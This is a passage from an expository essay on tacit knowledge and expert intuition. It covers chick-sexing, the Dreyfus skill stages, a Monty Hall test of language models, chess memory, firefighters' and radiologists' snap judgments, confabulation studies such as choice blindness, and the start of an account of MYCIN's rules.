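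The experiment doesn't show that a minute's reading is worth more than 24 years of practice. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and weighting the results by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Some photographs were also misleading, whereas professionals can squeeze a live chick to see the bead change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices could match professionals on the job, which also requires skilled hands. The researchers derived their rule from the same 18 photographs they used to test it, so the novices' unweighted 84% may overstate how well it works. The two groups of novices also came from different campuses, and the paper reports 16 people in the uninstructed group, although half of 36 is 18. Neither of these last two problems easily explains why the instructed novices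 improved on their own earlier scores by over 20 points.

So Polanyi's claim was too strong. Words and drawings conveyed a large part of a skill that had seemed impossible to teach that way, and drawing attention to the cue helped the novices instead of paralysing them. The sheet does work only because its readers can already tell a round shape from a pointed one, as Polanyi could fairly reply, but nearly everyone can do that.

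The professionals could also explain more of their skill than their reputation suggests. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and they said they looked for the bead. But none remembered seeing diagrams like those on the sheet during their training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work. On average they thought they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and they spent most of the following years learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of those types would have taught them much faster.

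Chick-sexing may be unusually easy to put into words because one visible contrast settles most cases. Biederman and Shiffrar say that people find it extraordinarily hard to learn rules that combine independent features, such as recognising a tank by both its six wheels on the ground and its curved hatch cover. When there is no simple contrast, they expect people to compare each case with a typical example or with many cues at once. People probably recognise faces this way.

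### The Dreyfus brothers and McDowell on experts without rules

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, thought that rules matter mostly to beginners. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill, which learning to drive illustrates. A novice follows the same rules in every situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and works out what matters for reaching it. A proficient driver enters a wet bend and feels at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

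On this account, experts respond to each situation as they learned to respond to many similar ones. They have stopped following rules altogether, rather than learning to apply the novice's rules faster. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How*, Dreyfus concluded that machines can't behave like experts, because machines follow rules and no expert can say what the rules are, if there are any. He also argued that machine learning wouldn't get around this, because expertise depends too deeply on having a body.

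The first inference fails because a neural network's rules are only rules for arithmetic, and none of them need be a rule that an expert would recognise. Dreyfus's prediction about learning has also failed for chess and Go, where programs that learned by playing now beat the best people. He was still partly right because, as Chuma and colleagues point out, the strongest systems in the line that began with the Go program AlphaGo choose what to pursue by valuations that nobody can state.

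In 2007, Dreyfus and the philosopher John McDowell debated whether expertise that doesn't depend on rules can still be rational. Dreyfus held that experts absorbed in what they are doing don't use concepts or reasons, and that stopping to think makes them worse. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could no longer make easy throws once he began to think about them. McDowell agreed that reflection can ruin a performance, but argued that an action can be rational without following from reflection. A hiker who sees a signpost pointing right may turn right without thinking, but she still turns because of the signpost and can say so if asked.

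Dreyfus objected that people may invent the reasons they give afterwards, which is a serious worry for any argument that relies on what the hiker says. But we can test McDowell's example without asking her anything. If someone turns the signpost round and she goes left, her action responds to reasons even though she did not deliberate. McDowell therefore has the better case on that point, though he has not shown that every expert can name what they responded to. Carlson needed two psychologists to help him do so.

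### What physicists know and don't write down

Collins and Thorne use tacit knowledge to argue that language models lack something human experts have. Their paper, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted in February 2026, starts with an earlier study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. Although a physics professor had written it and one recipient said it was professionally done, all the recipients declined to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, a kind of paper physicists had stopped taking seriously long ago.

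Collins and Thorne call these criteria almost entirely tacit and say that physicists learn them mainly by talking to each other in small groups, which language models can't join. But the physicists stated most of the criteria themselves when Collins asked. More accurately, they can name what counted against the paper but not how much each one counted. One of them volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein, and he can't decide from a list of criteria when to take that risk.

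The paper's experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the remaining box. The contestant should accept, because switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne told 20 language models that a few survivors were playing this game after the apocalypse, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 said yes. But a contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, and all ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol.

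The comparison behind this striking contrast was uneven. The researchers first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which may have led them to look for a twist. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, including two that gave an answer without an explanation. Several of the 20 models were versions of the same product, and newer models have since replaced them. Answering "switch" also isn't a mistake if the contestant still wants the car, as some of the people pointed out.

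Collins and Thorne expect models to solve this puzzle within a year or two of its publication, or sooner if developers add the answer by hand. They say this happened with an earlier variant with glass doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023 and later got it right, presumably because people had discussed it online. They think the model would again be absorbing what people had written, not becoming more intelligent.

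This makes their theory hard to refute, because they can attribute any success on a published puzzle to its publication. The theory doesn't easily explain one of their own trials, in which ChatGPT perfectly handled another version that Collins had made up, with ordinary doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". A better test would give people and current models the same introduction to a series of new, unpublished puzzles. If the models noticed the twist as often as the people did, Collins and Thorne could no longer attribute the models' success to discussions of those puzzles.

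## How expert intuition works and when it is reliable

A professional chicken sexer can tell a chick's sex in half a second and still need help to say what he saw. Psychologists have a fairly simple theory of how such judgments work. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who also helped to found AI research, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorsed this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying bad intuitions and Klein had spent much of his studying good ones.

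On this theory, a skilled intuition takes three steps:

1. Something in the situation provides a cue.
2. The cue matches a pattern that the expert has stored in memory from earlier cases.
3. The pattern brings up what the expert learned from those cases, such as what is wrong, what usually happens next or what to do.

The doctor on her evening round sees grey lips and quick breaths, which match those of patients who later collapsed, and she feels alarmed. An expert like her may notice only the third step, the alarm. Kahneman and Klein say that such recognition is no different in principle from noticing that a friend looks tired, or from a small child recognising a dog.

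### What chess masters see

Much of the early evidence came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found that the masters spent their time on better moves. To his surprise, they didn't consider more moves or look further ahead. He also found a large difference in memory. After looking for five seconds at a position from a game they didn't know, his masters and grandmasters could typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares.

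In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The first positions came from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces left. The master complained that some looked "unreasonable" or came halfway through an exchange of pieces, so Chase and Simon added nine calmer positions from a book of master games.

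| Player | Pieces correct, first set | Share correct, first set | Share correct, calmer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 62% | 81% |
| Strong amateur | about 8 | 34% | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | 18% | 33% |

Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces at random. On those boards the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master has a better memory for arrangements that occur in chess, not a better memory in general.

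Chase and Simon thought the master remembered groups of pieces, which they called chunks, the way most people remember the letters F, B and I as one item. To find the chunks, they timed the players as they put the pieces back. Pieces that went down within two seconds of each other usually belonged together, for example because one defended the other. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or a king sheltered in the corner. He recognised four of the nine calmer positions from games he knew, but he rebuilt those hardly any better than the rest (83% against 79%). This suggests that he relied on chunks rather than his memory of whole games.

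Chase and Simon expected all three players to remember the same number of chunks, with the master's chunks being larger. The master's first few chunks were larger, but he also remembered more of them, about 7.7 per position against the beginner's 5.3. The study was also very small, with only three players. When later researchers combined many experiments, they found that strong players do have an advantage on random boards, though the Psychonomic Society describes it as small. This probably supports the theory, because randomly scattered pieces sometimes form a familiar group by accident, and only someone who has stored that group can benefit.

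Remembering a board is also different from choosing a move. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected in the 1980s that recognition leaves out much of what makes a master strong, namely looking ahead and judging the resulting positions. Defenders of the theory reply that masters do look ahead, but use the patterns they recognise to decide which moves to examine. If so, recognition explains why a good move comes to mind quickly, but not everything the master does before playing it.

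### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers had guessed that commanders under time pressure would compare only two options. Instead, according to an account published by the USDA Forest Service, every commander said he had never made any decisions and just followed procedures.

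The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. At 127 of them, he had recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and had taken the action typical for it. He had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making, and it works roughly like this:

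1. Recognise what kind of situation this is. That brings up what to expect, which cues to watch and a usual course of action.
2. If the fit is good, act. If there is doubt and enough time, imagine carrying out the action here.
3. If it works in imagination, do it. If it nearly works, change it.
4. If it can't be made to work, take the next most usual action and return to step 2.
5. If events don't match what you expected, go back to step 1.

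One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was lying face down across the metal supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, couldn't find a simple way to adapt it, and then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

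The belt was made for large firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. A person who accepts the first option that seems to work may miss a better one that never comes to mind.

The commander had the first idea by intuition, then deliberated by imagining the harness on the woman. Most real expertise probably mixes the two like this. Simon may be right that an idea's arrival is "nothing more" than recognition, but the ladder belt was new to that kind of rescue, and recognition alone would have left the commander with two devices that didn't fit.

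An unmet expectation can also be a cue. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues offer a better explanation. They think he was reacting to the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect, a combination that didn't fit any fire he knew.

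These findings depend on what officers remembered, in some cases more than five years later. The researchers often had to infer the decision points, and when an officer couldn't think of an alternative, they sometimes suggested one that a novice might try. They didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. In their favour, they looked first for deliberate comparison and considered another description only when they found none. They studied how commanders decide rather than how often they are right, so 127 out of 156 isn't a success rate.

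### Half a second with a mammogram

Studies of radiologists do measure success, because researchers know which patients had cancer. Radiologists often say that a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, looks bad to them before they find anything wrong. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016) by showing experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists then rated each patient on a scale from certainly needing a recall to certainly normal, and marked on an outline of the breast where they thought the abnormality was.

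Evans and colleagues scored the ratings with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from a general tendency to call images abnormal:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist calls abnormal, and F is the share of normal images that she wrongly calls abnormal. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0, because H and F are equal. The radiologists scored about 1, as someone would by catching 69% of the abnormal cases and wrongly flagging 31% of the normal ones. A member of the team gave WBUR (2016) a slightly higher figure, about 75% correct when half of the images were abnormal, but said that nobody would want to screen for breast cancer this way.

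The radiologists did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. They weren't spotting a tumour out of the corner of an eye, and further experiments ruled out other simple explanations:

- They still beat chance when the left and right breasts came from different women, so they can't have relied only on a difference between the two sides.
- They beat chance with images of a patient's healthy breast when the visible cancer was in the other one.
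- They scored 1.06 on ordinary images but only 0.26 on blurred ones, so most of the information is in the fine detail.
- Other radiologists' ratings of how dense the tissue looked did not predict their judgments.

Radiologists could even do slightly better than chance (a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40) on patches about an eighth of a breast in size that did not include the tumour. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, reported a similar ability with earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer.

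People acquire this ability through experience. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that untrained viewers did no better than chance, even with unlimited time. But Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 untrained people nine practice sessions in which they were told only each image's category, not what to look for. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 had improved on every type of image, including those without a visible tumour. According to the recognition theory, experts develop their skill in the same way on a larger scale, by seeing examples and learning the answers without anyone stating a rule.

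The skill is weak, however. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* describes a test in which 39 radiologists glimpsed the same images on two occasions. On a scale where 1 means a radiologist's two sets of ratings agreed perfectly, only 13 reached 0.6, the study's minimum for reliability, and none reached 0.75, which would count as good. Different radiologists agreed with each other even less, at 0.31. So although radiologists beat chance on average, one radiologist's first impression is poor evidence about a single patient.

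### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman and Klein wanted to know when an expert's intuition deserves trust. If intuition is recognition, two conditions follow:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning cues with a stable relation to what happens next.
- The expert must have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

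Nurses who care for premature babies can develop reliable intuitions about infection because an infection affects a baby's body early, and a nurse who suspects one soon finds out whether she was right. Researchers studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they did it. When the researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of cues, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

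Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have raised its price, so there are few valid cues to learn, however long someone practises. Long-range political forecasting is similar. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed highly educated experts for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than untrained newspaper readers'.

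A regular environment doesn't help someone whose feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients. He had plenty of practice, but the results only seemed to confirm his skill.

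The conditions for reliable intuition apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. In a review of many occupations, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors fell into both groups. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. People with such uneven skills are especially likely to be overconfident, because success at one task seems like evidence of skill at the other.

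Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions also come from memory and feel the same. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students tested at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, though anyone can check it in a few seconds.

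As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well he would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even if it is unreliable, and a few weak facts that repeat each other are very consistent.

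Klein's experts seem less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face consequences when they are wrong, tend to decline questions outside their field. Even so, Kahneman and Klein advise against asking how sure someone feels. The safer course is to ask whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a real chance to learn it. Both questions are about the person's history and surroundings, so an outsider can often answer them without any account of how the person reached the judgment. (In fields with weak cues, a simple statistical formula often does better than the expert.)

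### Whether recognition is non-rational

An intuition of this kind is non-rational in two of the senses set out at the start, because the expert didn't deliberate and often can't state the grounds for the judgment. The judgment can still reflect evidence, since the expert could have acquired the skill only by learning from evidence.

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton argues more broadly that the feelings behind many intuitions, including moral ones, come from a system that learns. The system forms expectations about what will happen and how good or bad it will be, and corrects them when they turn out wrong. Someone who suddenly feels uneasy about a plan may therefore be drawing on a great deal of relevant experience without being able to name any of it. On Railton's view, such a feeling can be responsive to reasons even though no reasoning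 produced it.

The mammogram experiments support him on a narrow point. When the researchers replaced a normal image with an abnormal one, the ratings changed in the right direction more often than expected by chance. But many radiologists also changed their ratings when the image stayed the same, which is a different kind of failure, because a judgment based on evidence should not change when the evidence hasn't.

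Learning from past evidence doesn't guarantee the right response to new evidence, either. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters had learned to judge how long a building will stand from buildings with intact shielding, so they could respond to the flames and smoke as they had learned to and still be badly wrong. If someone told them about the damage, they would have to deliberate to overrule their intuition, because they had never had a chance to learn what such a fire looks like. Railton's argument works best when the new case resembles the ones the person learned from.

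Recognition gives little support to the fourth sense, in which nobody could explain the judgment. Kahneman and Klein hold that valid cues must be "specifiable, at least in principle", even if the expert doesn't know what they are. Researchers have found some of the cues for sick babies and burning houses, so the claim is easy to accept there. It is harder to be sure about mammograms. Researchers know that the information lies in fine detail spread across the breast, and *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements a computer takes from the image can predict radiologists' first impressions. But nobody has yet turned this into an instruction as short as the one that taught novices to sex chicks.

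Other people can sometimes check an intuition without identifying the cue behind it. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw moves that other grandmasters couldn't find, but according to Kahneman and Klein, weaker players could see that the moves were good once someone led them through the position. That gives them a justification for the move, but it doesn't explain why Kasparov thought of it and they didn't, which he may not know himself.

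## Whether people know what moved their judgments

A grandmaster may not know why a move occurred to him, but most people can say at once why they took a job or liked a film. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that such answers are often guesses. Their title reverses Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. If they are right, an expert's explanation may be worse than none, because listeners will mistake it for knowledge.

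### Identical stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question strange.

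Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together the ends of two cords hanging from a ceiling, but the cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

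According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own judgments by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment, not by remembering how they reached it. They get the answer from beliefs they share with everyone around them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may be reporting why people in general enjoy parties, after a quick check that his worst enemies weren't there. Such an explanation is right whenever the common belief happens to fit the case.

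This theory implies that an outsider who knows only the facts of the case should explain a judgment as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated her in four ways. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such details would affect someone's judgment. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

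| Rating | Readers' reports against the real effects | Readers' reports against outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but very inaccurate about their other judgments. Outsiders were accurate and inaccurate about the same judgments. But each correlation rests on only five points, because it compares group averages for five details. Since each woman rated just one applicant, we also can't tell from the experiment whether any particular woman knew what had influenced her.

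Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies don't prove people could never report accurately.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, make a more serious objection. Shoppers mostly looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before it and preferred the later pair unless it was worse. Because the pairs were identical, she would choose the last one. She could then truthfully say that she had judged by quality and that position meant nothing to her. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the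 last one hasn't chosen it because it was Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection are wrong about what introspection should reveal.

This is a good reason not to call the shoppers' answers confabulation, but it is only a possibility, because nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Even if they had, their explanations left out the effect of position. Guessing the right-hand pair would have predicted the next shopper's choice better than relying on what shoppers said about knit and weave.

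### Reasons for choices people hadn't made

Some shoppers would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, so the experiment can't identify which of them were mistaken. Two Swedish researchers, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, found a way to do so. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

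In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people each looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

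Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who saw how a badly performed trick worked, which left 354 switches. People noticed 46 of these (13%) at once. The researchers also interviewed everyone afterwards and let those who claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even on the most generous count, people detected no more than 26% of the switches. They were no better at noticing a switch when the two faces looked quite different than when they looked alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick.

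Most people readily explained choices they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people were certainly confabulating, because they cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Many explanations would have suited either woman.

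Ordinary explanations look the same as confabulated ones, but this doesn't show that they are confabulations too, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raise. People who are right about their reasons and people who are sincerely mistaken can be equally fluent, and the experiment shows that listeners can't tell them apart by their confidence or detail. The participants also had no reason to suspect a trick, and the researchers have no doubt that most people would have caught the switches if told to look for them.

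The faces in each pair were also roughly matched for attractiveness, so many preferences may have been slight. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions with only weak internal support. People may be harder to fool about choices they care about, though the same paper notes that experimenters have since produced choice blindness with political preferences and moral judgments.

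### The sugar factory

Psychologists use the term "implicit learning" for cases in which people seem to learn how to do something without being able to state what they have learned. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied it with computer simulations, including one of a sugar factory. A volunteer repeatedly chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. The computer used this formula, which the volunteers never saw:

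Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + ε

Pₜ is the current output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and ε is randomly −1, 0 or 1. The factory is confusing because output depends on the previous output, so the same workforce can give quite different results. Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the manager employs 900 workers from then on. Ignoring ε, output will jump to 12,000 tons, fall back to 6,000, and keep alternating.

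Practice made people better at controlling the system's output, but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Instruction alone improved only their answers. When Berry and Broadbent combined instruction with having people talk through their decisions as they worked, control improved too. In other experiments, people who were better at controlling such systems did worse on questions about them.

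There is a short rule for running the factory, even though the volunteers could not state one. The number of workers (in hundreds) should be halfway between the last output and the target (both in thousands of tons). With a target of 9,000 tons, a last output of 6,000 tons calls for 750 workers, or 700 or 800 if the manager can hire only in hundreds. A last output of 9,000 tons calls for 900.

The questionnaires may also have missed what the volunteers did know. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, pointed out that a good manager sees fewer situations. Someone who quickly reaches 9,000 tons and stays there never finds out what 300 workers would produce after an output of 2,000. A bad manager's output varies more widely, so he learns more of the answers. A good manager's low score may therefore reflect what she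 had a chance to see, rather than a separate, unconscious kind of learning. Berry helped to make this case against the usual reading of her own results.

Newell and Shanks think that many tests of awareness are just as poor. They argue that a fair test must meet four conditions:

- Irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible, shouldn't affect the answers.
- The questions should concern the information that people actually used.
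- The questions should come during the task or as soon as possible afterwards.
- People should have the same cues in front of them when they answer as when they decided.

In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings are "grammatical". They do better than chance but can't state the rules. But someone could succeed by noticing that a new string resembles an old one, or that certain pairs of letters often appear together. Asking them for the full grammar would then test knowledge they never had and didn't need.

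Better tests often find more self-knowledge. In one study that Newell and Shanks describe, family doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients, and researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each doctor gave to factors such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed their own weights, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own weighting. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so their insight was real but modest.

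In a reply to Newell and Shanks, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that weak measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but they think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. They add that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people can sometimes make a judgment without being able to report how they made it. A poorly designed questionnaire can't show whether or not this happens.

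### People who described their choices accurately

The best evidence that people can know what moved them comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants each made 100 choices between two homes to rent, using a table that described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. Another group did the same with films, and had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen.

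The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had really counted. Their basic model gives each home a value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The computer searches for the weights that best predict the person's 100 choices. Only about 40% of people seemed to use the full formula. The others simplified, for example by judging by one attribute alone or by counting how many attributes favoured each home, so the researchers also fitted versions of the model for these methods. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full formula, which probably made people seem less self-aware than they were.

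The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The people who had made the choices still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Their reports therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This result doesn't quite prove introspection, because people might know from past experience that they hate small homes. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against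 that explanation.

The results surprised decision scientists. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 of them, the average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted only 0.32.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else. *Choice blindness* and this study therefore agree at least that feeling sure of one's reasons is a poor sign of being right about them.

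The study is weaker evidence about intuition than its headline result suggests. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. In the studies of homes, about half relied on a single attribute, though the average correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Someone who decides to go by traffic and then does so for 100 choices is deliberating, so it is no surprise that she can say what she did. The table also named every attribute for her, whereas a doctor on her evening round has no list that includes "greyish lips". Morris and colleagues suspect that people may be less aware of influences that nobody spells out. Other researchers have studied the same question in language models. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), for example, asks the models what drove their choices.

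### Reasons for other people

Nisbett and Wilson describe where people get their reasons, but not why people produce them so readily. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the main function of reasons is to help people justify themselves to others and persuade them. On this view, a person usually reaches a conclusion by intuition and then looks for reasons that an audience would accept. This would explain why people are easily satisfied with arguments for their own side but demanding about everyone else's. It would also explain why so few of Johansson's participants were lost for words. They would have heard "Why did you choose her?" as a request for a justification and found one in the face in front of them.

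One objection is that people also reason when they have nobody to persuade, and change their minds as a result. The fire commander, for example, imagined using the rescue harness on the injured woman, saw that it wouldn't work, and rejected the idea. Mercier and Sperber can reply that reasoning may be useful in private even if it evolved for argument, just as people talk to themselves although language is for talking to others. With that reply they can keep their claim about what reasoning is for, but the claim then can't show whether a particular reason came before or after the judgment.

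A reason can serve a social purpose and still be true. The people in the study of homes may have been justifying their choices, but they still described well how much weight they gave each factor. If a person's stated reasons never matched her behaviour, others would soon stop accepting them.

### Which explanations to believe

People's explanations are most reliable when the factors behind a judgment have names and the person was paying attention to them, as with the table of homes. They are also fairly reliable when the person has learned explicit rules for making the judgment. Nisbett and Wilson thought a mechanic could say how he decides whether a car has ignition trouble, but they attributed this to his knowledge of the rules of his trade rather than to introspection.

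People explain their judgments poorly when they were influenced by something nobody would count as a reason, such as the order of the options or a passing hint. These influences can matter a great deal. By varying the number of bystanders, the psychologists Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Their participants persistently denied that the other bystanders had affected them, and more careful questioning might not have helped, because they did not know to look for this influence.

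Experts' explanations of their intuitions are mostly untested. The nurses who sensed infections in premature babies could later name cues, but that doesn't prove those cues caused their alarm. Chick-sexing is a rare exception, because once novices judged by the shape Carlson had pointed out, their mistakes came to match the professionals'.

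## Recovering an expert's judgment as rules or as a formula

Biederman and Shiffrar used both Carlson's testimony and photographs of chicks to put his skill into words. Most attempts to make expert judgment explicit have relied more heavily on one kind of evidence. Some researchers interview experts and write down rules. Others ignore what experts say and look for a formula that reproduces their decisions. An interviewer may record a reason that never influenced the expert, and a formula may match experts' decisions without resembling how they reached them.

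### MYCIN's rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections such as meningitis. They interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into several hundred rules. Rule 27, which appears in lecture notes from MIT, has three conditions and a conclusion:

- If the organism is gram-negative (it loses a violet dye that other bacteria keep),
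- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, where 1 means the conclusion is certain and 0 means there is no evidence either way.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, a method that programmers call backward chaining. UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* gives the procedure, which is roughly this if we ignore the certainty factors:

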